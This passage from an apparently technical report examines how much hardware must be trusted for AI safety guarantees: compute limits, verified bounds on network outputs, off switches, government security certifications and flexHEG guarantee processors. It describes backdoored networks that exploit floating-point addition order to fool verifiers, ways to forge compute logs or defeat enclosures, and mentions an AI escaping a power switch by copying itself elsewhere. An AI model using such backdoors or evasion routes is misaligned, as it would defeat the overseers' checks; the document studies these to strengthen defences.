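Tan and colleagues proved by hand that, if the hardware meets certain conditions, no program using these instructions, even a malicious one, reveals a secret, including through its timing. They then used a commercial tool to check that no secret leaks through the outputs of the unit's RTL design. The tool found no leaks in three sound designs and found the leaks in four flawed ones, including a multiplier that finished early when one of its inputs was zero. The result assumes that the random number generator, the key exchange and the encryption circuits work, and it excludes analog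 leaks, such as those through power use and electromagnetic radiation.

It also covers only confidentiality. A unit that answered every addition with an encrypted zero would leak nothing, but its answers would be useless. The design also could not enforce the limit check, because a hostile main processor could skip the comparison. Enforcing the limit therefore requires including the main processor in the trusted computing base, which keeping the secret does not require.

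### Keeping a training run under a compute limit

A limit on training compute concerns how many operations the accelerators perform, and it doesn't matter whether their answers are right. Suppose that a rule limits a run to 10²⁶ operations and that each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, 10,000 chips can perform at most

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²⁵

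operations, so they stay under the limit whatever software they run. An inspector who can establish the number of chips, their top speed and the dates needs no trusted circuits in the chips.

With 50,000 chips, the ceiling rises to 4.32 × 10²⁶ operations, and the inspector has to know how much each chip contributed to the run. Each accelerator needs a counter that its software cannot reset or bypass, a key for signing the reports, and a way to link the count to a particular run. A small guarantee processor attached to the accelerator, as in the flexHEG proposal, could provide all three. The counter can be simple enough to verify. Yao and colleagues proved that a domain cannot exceed its quota for using a mailbox, although their circuit counts messages and time instead of arithmetic operations.

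The claim is about a total, so one undeclared data centre whose chips lack counters could make it false, even if every installed counter worked perfectly. Much of what remains to be trusted is therefore that the inventory of chips is complete, which no proof about a circuit can show.

### Bounding a neural network's outputs

A proved bound on a neural network's outputs relies on the accelerator's arithmetic, which is therefore part of the trusted computing base. A typical bound is robustness. An image classifier is robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image x′ within a distance ε of x. Most robustness proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but chips usually round results to floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits.

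Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. The common 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴) and 16,777,218, but not the whole number between them. Suppose that the last step of a network calculates the motor's speed by adding 101, −1, −16,777,216 and 16,777,216. The exact sum is 100, which is within the limit. A chip that adds the numbers in this order also gets 100:

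((101 − 1) − 16,777,216) + 16,777,216 = −16,777,116 + 16,777,216 = 100

Now suppose that the chip starts with −16,777,216 and −1. Their sum, −16,777,217, lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to −16,777,216. The −1 has vanished, and the rest of the calculation is

(−16,777,216 + 16,777,216) + 101 = 101

The chip has followed the rounding rules exactly and still sends the motor a number above the limit.

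Accelerators add many numbers in parallel, so the order of addition is often not fixed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* that it can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (how many inputs the chip processes together). In some systems it changes at random. To show how an attacker could exploit this, the researchers hid extra neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits. The neurons add large and small numbers, much like the sum above, and make the network give wrong answers if the result indicates a particular order. On a GPU running the PyTorch library, one of these networks classified 0.11% of test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time. In an ordinary network, a different order would normally change the outputs only very slightly.

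### What network verifiers do about rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers can exploit verifiers that ignore rounding. They searched for inputs that refute the claims of a complete verifier, which confirms every true robustness claim and so has no safety margin to absorb rounding. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues designed a network to cause numerical errors in the verifier's own search for a proof.

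Many verifiers guard against their own rounding with interval arithmetic. They carry a lower and an upper bound through the calculation, always rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The resulting interval is certain to contain the exact answer, but it may not contain the chip's answer. In the motor example, the order that gives 100 needs no rounding, so a verifier using that order gets the interval [100, 100] and confirms the limit. A chip using the other order still outputs 101. If the verifier follows the chip's order, the intervals are

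[−16,777,218, −16,777,216], then [−2, 0], then [99, 101]

and the last one contains both answers. Szász and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Interval arithmetic covers the chip's result if the verifier follows the chip's order, but if the order is unknown or random, there are sums for which it fails. Following whichever order gives the most extreme result would also work, but they suspect that no efficient method can always find it.

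Researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the hardest of the order-dependent backdoors and a backdoor triggered by a numerical precision different from the verifier's. None of the computers they tried triggered that order-dependent backdoor, but the precision backdoor worked as intended.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a more cautious method would absorb the rounding. The method calculates a constant L that limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If m(x) is the gap between the winning class's score and a rival's, the method certifies the image when, for every rival,

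m(x) > L × ε

L usually overestimates the change, which leaves some margin for error. Murray examined a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and has a machine-checked correctness proof. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. At the standard distances, his search found no false certificates among the test images.

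He then tampered with the digit-reading network by adding a million to every neuron in one layer and cancelling the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In floating point, the huge intermediate numbers cause rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them wrongly. After similar tampering with a network for small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. So even a formally verified certifier can issue false certificates for a network that someone has deliberately tampered with.

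Murray's remedy is to subtract an allowance for rounding. If m̂(x) is the gap that the chip actually computes, the new condition is

m̂(x) − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

L applies only to the exact network, so comparing the chip's results at x and x′ also requires bounds on how far rounding moves each one from the exact result. These bounds are E₁ at x and E₂ at x′.

The underlying error bound for a sum holds for any order of addition. It is roughly the number of terms, times the largest relative error of one rounding (2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format), times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For the motor example this gives

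4 × 2⁻²⁴ × 33,554,534 ≈ 8

so every order gives a speed between about 92 and 108. A proof based on this bound would not confirm the limit of 100 unless the designers brought the exact sum below 92.

The allowance rules out some valid certificates. The share of test images certified fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing, which is a serious limitation because accelerators often run networks at 16 bits or fewer.

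Murray's theory has a machine-checked proof for one fixed order of addition, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The networks ran on an ordinary processor that rounded after every operation. Fused operations, hardware-specific code and reduced-precision accelerators remain future work. Murray lists many verifiers that assume real arithmetic, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, and several others that account for rounding in the network, including DeepPoly. But DeepPoly was among the verifiers that missed Szász and colleagues' hardest backdoor, so accounting for rounding didn't protect it against an unexpected order of additions.

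The trusted hardware for a robustness proof includes the accelerator's adders and multipliers, the memory that holds the weights, and the circuits that control the order and precision of the calculation. Every operation has to stay within the error the proof allows, but it doesn't have to match the exact real-number result.

Some bounds can hold without a trusted accelerator. If the claim is only that no speed above 100 reaches the motor, a gate can check each output. A gate can't check robustness, because a single output does not show what the network would have done with a slightly different input. People can also test whether an accelerator did a particular calculation correctly, for instance with Freivalds' check or a cryptographic proof of computation.

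### Switching a device off

A broken off switch does not satisfy its safety claim, unlike a gate that breaks down and blocks everything. The least hardware that must be trusted to switch a device off is a switch in its only power line that the device cannot affect. The switch then works even if the accelerator and the processor are faulty or malicious. A battery or second power supply needs a switch too, and the trusted computing base includes any circuit that can restore the power. If switching off means sending a command to the operating system, the base also includes that system and the processor running it.

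Protection against attackers can delay an off switch. Yao and colleagues added a reset guard so that an untrusted resource manager could not interrupt a program such as the one controlling an insulin pump. During a session, the guard would also block a legitimate reset command. They require every session to have a time limit, so people can rely on a reset once the session ends. Cutting the power would still work immediately.

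A power switch also stops only the device it controls. If an AI system has already copied itself to another data centre, it will keep running even if the switch works perfectly.

### Trusted hardware by claim

The last column assumes that engineers have proved the design of the trusted hardware correct.

| Claim | Smallest trusted hardware | Main residual trust |
|---|---|---|
| A proof was checked correctly | One processor, its memory and the connection that carries the verdict | The theorem is the intended one, the checker's rules are sound, and the physical machine worked during the check |
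| No action leaves without passing a gate | The gate's processor and memory, the output wiring, and the isolation from the accelerator | No other output path exists, the gate's rule is the right one, and nobody has tampered with the gate |
| A training run stayed under a compute limit | A counter and signing key for each accelerator, or no trusted circuits if the number of chips and their top speed keep the total low enough | The inventory includes every chip that took part, and the reports come from those chips |
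| A neural network's outputs satisfy a proved bound | The accelerator's arithmetic, memory and control circuits | Every operation stays within the assumed rounding error, and the weights on the chip are the ones in the proof |
| A device can always be switched off | A switch in every power line, out of the device's reach | No hidden power source exists, and the switch works when someone uses it |

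## What the highest security evaluation classes demand of hardware

Governments have graded secure computers since the 1980s. Independent evaluators examine a product's design, test it and compare it with published criteria. A requirement for provably correct hardware would most likely appear in the top grades, which call for mathematical proofs, often because the product will protect military secrets. None of the main schemes requires a proof down to a processor's gates. Evaluators test and inspect the hardware instead, and proofs cover it only in a few special cases.

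### Class A1 of the Orange Book

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, grades computer systems from division D (minimal protection) to division A (verified protection), whose only class is A1. An A1 system has the same security features as a system in B3, the class below, but its developer must provide stronger evidence that those features were built correctly.

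The developer first writes a formal model of the security policy, such as the rule that nobody without clearance may read a classified file, and proves that the model is consistent and supports the policy. The developer then writes a formal top-level specification, which describes mathematically what each function of the trusted computing base does, and shows that it agrees with the model, by formal proof where tools exist and by informal argument elsewhere. Finally, the developer needs only an informal argument that the actual hardware, firmware and software match the specification. An A1 system therefore need not contain any formally verified program or processor. The National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (1989) likewise accepted tools that could verify only designs, though it encouraged toolmakers to go further.

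The formal specification must describe the hardware mechanisms that keep programs in separate domains, along with any hardware or firmware in the trusted computing base whose properties are visible at the base's interface. Strictly internal mechanisms need only a clear description elsewhere in the documentation. The Orange Book gives mapping registers and direct memory access as examples. A faulty network card could use direct memory access to overwrite the limit of 100, and an A1 developer might cover that route with documentation alone.

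A1 also has requirements for the physical machine. The system must be able to check periodically whether its on-site hardware and firmware are working correctly. Distribution procedures must ensure that the hardware, firmware and software customers receive exactly match the master copies. Evaluators try to break in, and the system fails if they find any design flaw.

A short passage called "Beyond Class A1" describes what might come next. Formal verification would extend to source code, and only cleared staff would design the system. Evaluators would also give "consideration" to whether compilers, other tools, and the underlying hardware and firmware work correctly. The passage doesn't call for proof that they do, and it describes most of the planned improvements as beyond the technology of the time. The department never turned these plans into a class.

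The Orange Book's preface explains why so much hardware could go unexamined. In the best systems, a reference monitor checks every access to data, and it is strong enough that "most of the components can be completely untrusted". The same reasoning applies to a gate in front of an AI system, but not to the processor that runs the reference monitor.

### The hardware in A1 systems

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was the first system evaluated against A1's requirements for formal specification and verification, according to Benzel's *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (1984). The evaluation summary, *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*, records that it received the A1 rating. The rated product included hardware, a Honeywell minicomputer with an added Security Protection Module that checked requests to use memory and devices. By contrast, Ford Aerospace's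 *KSOS Final Report* (1981) describes a similar project, a "provably secure" replacement for Unix that ran on an unmodified commercial computer.

Honeywell had considered how to verify SCOMP's hardware years before the evaluation. Kilgore's *Probabilistic Measures of Compromise* (1976), written for the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, compared the available methods. He found little evidence that the kind of proofs then being developed for operating systems could be meaningfully applied to SCOMP's hardware, though he thought they might eventually become a viable alternative. He recommended simulating the processor and security module one instruction at a time, then testing the real circuits at extreme temperatures, voltages and clock speeds. Factory inspectors would compare each finished security module with a reference unit or a photograph of one.

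Kilgore treated hardware failure as a question of probability, as functional-safety standards with numerical targets do. The design goal was a chance of less than 0.000001 per hour that a failure would compromise security, or about one compromise in 114 years of continuous use. He equated this with secure operation 99.9999% of the time, which is true only if a compromise lasts an hour on average:

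share of time compromised ≈ rate × average duration = 10⁻⁶ per hour × 1 hour = 10⁻⁶

If a compromise went unnoticed for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the share would rise to 0.1%. The risk therefore depends on how long a compromise goes unnoticed as well as on the rate, and Kilgore's analysis was also meant to determine how often SCOMP should run diagnostic software.

To estimate the rate, he recommended that engineers list the ways each functional unit could fail and trace the effects by hand. He put the confidence in this method at above 85%, compared with above 99% for the most thorough simulation of faults. But that simulation's running time grew with the number of gates to the power of 2.5. SCOMP's six main units had 34,800 gates in total, and the smallest had 2,500, so simulating all six together would have cost

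(34,800 / 2,500)^2.5 ≈ 720

times as much as simulating the smallest. Simulating them one at a time would have cost only about 70 times as much, but could miss faults that spread between units. Kilgore's report was a plan, and SCOMP's evaluators in the 1980s may have asked for different evidence.

The GEMSOS security kernel shows that an A1 system could also run on a mass-market processor. According to *GemSeal Guard*, a vendor's product description, the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated the kernel at A1 in a network processor made by Gemini Computers and used it in BLACKER, an A1 system for protecting network traffic. GEMSOS relied on the protection rings and memory segmentation of Intel's 80286 processor to keep programs apart, so its security depended on circuits that Intel designed for the general market.

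### What the Common Criteria add

European governments wrote their own criteria, ITSEC, in the early 1990s. According to Britain's *Certified Product List*, evaluators using ITSEC could certify a product that relied on other hardware or software for some of its security functions, and the certification report would record this dependence. The Common Criteria, an international standard, later replaced both ITSEC and the Orange Book.

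A developer using the Common Criteria first defines the target of evaluation, which can be a program, a chip or a complete machine. An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, then determines how closely evaluators examine that target. The standard calls a description semiformal if it uses a restricted syntax with defined meanings, and formal if those meanings also rest on established mathematics. Version 3.1, which preceded the current edition, has these requirements at the top three levels:

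| Evidence | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the security policy | Not required | Formal | Formal |
| Functional specification | Semiformal | Semiformal | Semiformal, with an additional formal version |
| Design | Semiformal | Semiformal, in more detail | Semiformal, with a formal high-level design |
| Link from design to source code or circuit drawings | Mapping for a sample | Complete mapping | Complete mapping |
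| Attacker that the product must resist | Moderate ability | High ability | High ability |

At EAL7, the developer must also prove that the formal high-level design matches the formal functional specification. Below the high-level design, evaluators review a mapping instead of a proof. A chip can therefore reach EAL7 with a proof about its main blocks and how they interact, but none about its RTL.

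The current edition, CC:2022, moved the assurance levels into a separate part of the standard but didn't extend the required proofs to the implementation. It also lets a developer apply different levels of assurance to different parts of one product. For example, the maker of an accelerator could have its security processor examined more strictly than its arithmetic units. Other documents set out what evaluators must do for particular types of product. Common Criteria's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024) is one of these, and is mandatory for evaluations within its scope.

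A certificate for a secure system may not cover the hardware. GlobalPlatform, an industry body, runs a separate certification scheme for trusted execution environments, which use hardware to help isolate a program from the rest of a machine. Its *Certificate of Security Evaluation Kinibi 410A* (2019) covers an operating system for such environments. The certificate records a full evaluation, but only software is ticked among the three possible parts (hardware, firmware and software), so it gives a buyer no assurance about the chip that has to enforce the isolation.

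### Diodes, smartcards and partitioned processors

Hardware has reached EAL7 when its job is very simple. A data diode lets information flow from one network to another but not back, and the Dutch company Fox-IT obtained an EAL7 certificate with additional requirements for one. An optical diode has a light source on the sending side and a detector on the receiving side, with no light source pointing the other way. If l is the state of the sending side and h is the state of the receiving side, the claim is that

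next(l, h₁) = next(l, h₂)

for any two receiving states h₁ and h₂, where "next" gives the sender's next state. In other words, nothing on the receiving side affects the sender. There is so little circuitry that a high-level design covers nearly everything relevant. The residual trust is mainly physical, for example that the detector emits no usable light and that no other cable connects the networks.

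Smartcard chips are far more complex. Attackers can also physically handle them, so evaluators try to extract their secrets with lasers, probes and measurements of power use. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists an Atmel microcontroller that French authorities certified in 2007 at EAL5 "augmented", which means that it also met some requirements from higher levels. The additions were stricter security at the development site, a search for ways to misuse the chip, and a tougher analysis of its vulnerabilities, none of which is a proof. Infineon, NXP and other manufacturers have since obtained certificates at EAL6 augmented, which requires a formal model of the security policy but not a proof that the processor executes its instructions correctly.

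A separation kernel is a small operating system that divides a computer into isolated partitions. A protection profile is a standard set of security requirements for one type of product, and the US government's profile for separation kernels made hardware part of the product being evaluated. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B met the profile in 2008 at EAL6 augmented, on a specific circuit board with a PowerPC processor. The formal work covered the kernel. For the hardware platform, the profile required a specification, tests and a vulnerability analysis. The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011 because conforming to it did not by itself give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel. A later operating system, INTEGRITY Enterprise OS – Archon Edition, may run only on named devices, including one with an Intel Core i5 processor, but the product evaluated was the software alone.

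The AAMP7G, a processor from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, is the clearest exception. Its microcode, the built-in instruction sequences that control the processor's circuits, does the job of a separation kernel. Rockwell Collins used the ACL2 theorem prover to show that this microcode keeps partitions apart, and in 2005 the NSA approved the chip to handle data at several classification levels at once.

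The property they proved concerns two possible states of the machine, s and t, in which the same partition is active. Write s[a] for the contents of memory area a in state s. Let P be the memory areas of the active partition, and let D(a) be the areas that the policy allows to influence a. Then

s[a] = t[a], and s[b] = t[b] for every b in both D(a) and P ⇒ next(s)[a] = next(t)[a]

So after one step, an area's contents can depend only on what the area held before, which partition is active, and whatever the policy lets that partition pass to the area. Suppose area a stores the limit of 100 and the policy lets nothing in the network software's partition influence it. Then no data in that partition can affect the limit while the partition is active.

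The proof used a model that closely matched the microcode, and reviewers compared the two by hand. The proof depends on the assumption that the circuits carry out the microcode correctly. The AAMP7G therefore has a proof of its isolation mechanism but no proof that a comparison instruction gives the right answer, and the limit check needs both to work.

### Physical tests under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, a US standard for devices and programs that perform encryption, called modules, puts more weight on physical attacks. Laboratories test whether a module's algorithms give known correct answers and whether the module meets one of four security levels. For physical protection, Level 1 requires little more than production-quality components. Level 2 requires an attack on the enclosure to leave visible evidence. At Level 3, opening a cover or door must make the module erase its unprotected keys.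 Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. Some designers of enclosures for AI chips use Level 4 devices as models.

A laboratory can check these features by attacking samples. A pass shows that the samples resisted the attacks the testers tried. No level requires a proof that the module's entire circuit design is correct, so a module with an excellent enclosure could still contain a design error that its tests missed.

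As under the Common Criteria, the module's boundary determines how much hardware the laboratory examines. Honeywell (2019) describes a module that qualified as hardware under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, although it is only one block inside a commercial phone chip, the Snapdragon 660. FIPS 140-2 also required the boundary around any software to include the processor that ran it, according to test requirements reproduced on Mozilla's wiki. FIPS 140-3 allows a pure software module, such as the one Honeywell (2025) documents for its mobile devices, to leave the processor and operating system outside the boundary. Laboratories still test the software on a particular platform, but the software is exempt from the physical requirements.

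### Unnecessary or unattainable?

Across these schemes, proofs tend to cover the security policy and the high-level design, while assurance for hardware comes from tests, inspections and controlled distribution. Proofs extend further into the hardware only when a small part of it enforces the policy, as in the diode and the AAMP7G. Evaluators may have thought hardware proofs unnecessary, or they may have wanted them but thought them unattainable.

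For the early years, the evidence favours the second explanation. Kilgore looked for a usable method of hardware proof and didn't find one, and the Orange Book described most improvements over A1 as beyond the technology of the time. Even Viper, later in the 1980s, was only partially verified, according to *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*. The NSA has also spent years researching more trustworthy hardware and software, according to an editor's letter in its publication *The Next Wave*, which suggests it did not consider the existing evidence sufficient.

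But technical limits don't explain every gap. Developers in 1985 could have described direct memory access in a formal specification even if they couldn't prove the circuit correct, but A1 didn't require them to. Complete proofs for small processors have existed since the early 1990s, yet CC:2022 still doesn't require them for even the simplest chips. There may be good reasons for this. A proof of a smartcard's logic wouldn't stop someone from reading its key through its power use, so an evaluator with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on attacking the chip instead. A general requirement for proofs would also have excluded almost every commercial processor.

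The top grades are only weak evidence that AI safety guarantees can do without verified hardware. They show that governments trusted tested but unproved processors with classified data, but those processors could still have had exploitable errors. Even EAL7 requires resistance only to attackers with a defined high level of ability, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro worry about an adversary that would be better at finding flaws than any human evaluator.

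### Certificates for AI accelerators

As of October 2026, no AI accelerator or security processor inside one appears to hold a Common Criteria certificate at EAL6 or EAL7. This is less certain for the security processors, because certificates often identify chips only by part number, and a certificate for a small security block might not mention the accelerator that contains it.

The Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* lists graphics processing units (GPUs) among the components of a platform, next to processors, network controllers and firmware, so a certified computer could include a GPU. But the profile covers the security functions that a platform provides to the software running on it, so a certificate would not prove that the GPU multiplies matrices correctly. A certificate for the GPU's security processor would be even narrower. It could support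 a claim about the chip's keys or start-up code, and perhaps about a compute counter if the evaluation covered one, but it would not prove a bound on a neural network's outputs.

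## Guarantee processors for AI chips

Several of the safety claims above depend on only a small part of an AI chip working correctly. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are the most detailed plan for building such a part. Each accelerator would share a sealed case with a guarantee processor, a small chip that checks whether the accelerator's use obeys agreed rules. The guarantee processor could report the result to others or block uses that break the rules. David Dalrymple, who also led the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, developed the original concept. ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it that appeared in April 2025.

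The plan is mainly meant for agreements between rival states, which are reluctant to let each other inspect their AI laboratories and have no third party they all trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the chips as that third party. A developer could then show that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number or the training method. The chips could also restrict where they run, or keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) encrypted everywhere except on approved devices.

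### The processor and the interlock

A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, and its makers can publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends that it run general-purpose programs, so that people can change the rules later. It also needs a reliable clock, a random number generator and a private key for signing its reports.

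The guarantee processor can check only the data it receives. A device in a spare slot of the server could read the accelerator's memory, but only through other components, and an attacker might use one of them to supply false readings. Petrie and Aarne's more robust design therefore routes all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator through a component called the interlock, so the guarantee processor can inspect the real traffic and stop it. The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the case, and the guarantee processor determines which accelerators can work together by controlling access to the keys.

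This lets the guarantee processor treat the accelerator as a black box, because nobody can use the results until they pass through the interlock. As with the gate in front of the motor, the interlock must be the only way out. But the traffic doesn't show how much computing happened between input and output, which matters for enforcing a compute limit.

An interlock has to keep up with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption for Nvidia's H100, which can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. They assume that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations, so the share of the chip's computing power is

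bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic | Bytes per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, the fast links between nearby accelerators | 900 × 10⁹ | 3% |
| The accelerator's high-bandwidth memory | 3,000 × 10⁹ | 11% |
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 × 10⁹ | 0.5% |

(Their printed formula for PCIe contains the memory's bandwidth by mistake, but 0.5% is the right answer for PCIe.)

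The route to the wider network is the easiest to encrypt, and it already has a suitable component, the network interface controller. Data centres can replace the controller without redesigning the accelerator, so Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising place for outsiders to add an interlock. However, an interlock there can monitor only the traffic that passes through the controller. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink without using the network controllers, so the interlock would have to treat all 72 as a single black box, and the sealed case would have to enclose them all.

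The guarantee processor may also have to do some of the accelerator's work again, to check random samples of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one streaming multiprocessor, the basic computing unit of an Nvidia chip. They count 192 of these in a Blackwell chip, so the guarantee processor would need about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, though they think less could be workable. For an accelerator that does 10¹⁵ operations per second, this means

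10¹⁵ / 192 ≈ 5 × 10¹² operations per second

A simple processor that completes one instruction per clock cycle at 100 MHz executes 10⁸ instructions per second. The small processors with complete correctness proofs are therefore far too slow for this job. Designers could add a separate arithmetic unit, but it would need its own correctness proof.

### The secure enclosure

A correct guarantee processor can't stop someone from rewiring the board around it, so it sits with the accelerator and its memory inside a secure enclosure. The strength the enclosure needs depends on what the owner has promised. If a country has promised only to report its past use of the chips truthfully, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because inspectors can see afterwards that someone has opened it, and a country would struggle to hide thousands of opened enclosures.

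If the chip has to enforce a rule in the future, its owner might break in openly, so a tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect the break-in and disable the accelerator before the attacker can reach the guarantee processor. Typically, a conductive mesh surrounds the device, and a circuit monitors the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone damages it. Other sensors watch for abnormal temperatures, voltages or radiation, and a battery powers the monitoring circuit and sensors when the device has no external power. For existing chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest disabling the accelerator with a voltage surge from capacitors. New chips could instead contain thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches that permanently stop the circuits from working.

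A different kind of enclosure works without a battery. The device derives its secret key from physical irregularities in the enclosure wall, so breaking the wall destroys the key. But generating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.

Companies have sold secure enclosures for cryptographic devices for decades, and in 2025 four such devices held the top FIPS 140 rating. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) calculated that a 700-watt chip behind a copper wall 2 cm thick would be 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. They thought that designers could probably solve this problem, perhaps with liquid cooling inside the enclosure, but that specific designs would need thermal calculations.

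Accelerators also break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Every repair that involves opening an enclosure gives someone a chance to tamper with it. Manufacturers could seal in spare accelerators so that a unit keeps working after a few failures. But this requires larger enclosures, so an attacker who defeats one gains access to many accelerators.

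### Counting operations across many accelerators

A limit on training compute shows how these parts would work together. The count has to include every floating-point operation that could have contributed to a model, even if the work moved between thousands of accelerators. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each interlock keeps a log of how many operations every contributing accelerator has done. The method has four steps:

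1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to erase any earlier work. This relies on the power staying off long enough and on the accelerator having no hidden memory that keeps its contents without power.
2. The interlock gives its accelerator a new session number and sets the count to zero. This relies on a random number generator to avoid duplicate numbers, and on circuits that prevent a reset at any other time. If an owner could reset the count without erasing the memory, earlier work would no longer count.
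3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock sends its entire log first. This relies on there being no other way out of the enclosure, and on the encryption hardware to prevent changes to the log on the way.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count. This relies on the sender's interlock and enclosure, because the receiver can't check the counts for itself.

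Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to B. B does 1,000 more and sends its result back, with a log that lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A's interlock has already counted the 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. If the interlocks kept a single running total instead, A's interlock would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

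Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for a million accelerators is roughly 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

These steps assume that the interlock knows how many operations its accelerator has done, so the design no longer treats the accelerator entirely as a black box. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the accelerator's performance counters, scanning the programs it receives or estimating the number from its power use. The counters are circuits inside the accelerator, so relying on them adds them to the trusted computing base. Scanning the programs assumes that the accelerator runs them as written. Power use is harder to fake but gives only an approximate count.

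A cruder method would use the upper limit from the earlier compute example, which is top speed multiplied by running time. An accelerator running at 40% of its top speed would then appear to have done 2.5 times as much work as it did.

A developer could also disguise the results of an earlier training run as ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock can record a digest of all data from outside, and an auditor can later confirm that the data are genuine. Alternatively, the rules can require a long delay before anyone uses outside data. Suppose each run may use at most 10²⁶ operations and the delay is three months. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and give 30 months.)

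The count also depends on the security of the other devices in the cluster. Each accelerator sends the same data to many others, so the design gives it one encryption key that all its recipients share. Someone who extracts the key from one recipient could forge messages from the sender, including logs with false counts. As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne propose that each sender periodically sign a digest of its past messages, using a private key that no recipient has. This doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the sender's own interlock. The trusted computing base for a run on 100,000 separately enclosed accelerators therefore includes 100,000 interlocks and enclosures.

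### What the designers want instead of a proof

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out the idea, does not call for formal verification. Petrie and Aarne mention it only twice, in passing, to note that Nvidia appears to have verified some security logic and that complex components are hard to verify this way. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie are more encouraging. They consider the guarantee processor's logical design "particularly amenable" to checks of its correctness, and physical defences much less so, but they don't require a proof either.

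What they do want is an open design, so that outsiders can look for errors and backdoors. Inspectors would then compare the design with detailed images of randomly chosen chips, to check what a design-level proof leaves open. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in 1,000. If n devices contain a hidden change and inspectors sample a fraction p of all devices, the chance of picking at least one altered device is

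1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/1,000, the chance of sampling at least one altered device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them, about 10% if there are 100, and 0.1% if there is only one. If inspectors saved money by imaging only one in ten of the sampled devices, their chance of imaging any of 1,000 altered devices would be about 10%. Sampling can therefore help enforce a limit on large training runs, because breaking the limit requires altering many accelerators. It offers almost no protection against the theft of a model's weights, because one altered device may be enough.

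Petrie and Aarne also suggest running some or all of the rules on configurable chips (FPGAs). Auditors can read the configuration, and the regular structure of an FPGA might make physical irregularities easier to spot. Users can switch between configurations that do the same job, so a hidden circuit aimed at one configuration may not work against another.

Another option is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers and have them all run the same program. For three processors, Petrie and Aarne propose "¾ voting", which appears to be a mistake for two out of three. A majority vote prevents one faulty or malicious processor from deciding the outcome. Aarne and Petrie describe a version with one processor for each of two rival blocs of countries, in which the device locks if the outputs differ. Neither bloc could cheat with its own processor, but either could shut down the other's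 chips by making its own processor give a different output. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

Everyone would also have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs. It could be very small, which makes it a good candidate for a proof of correctness.

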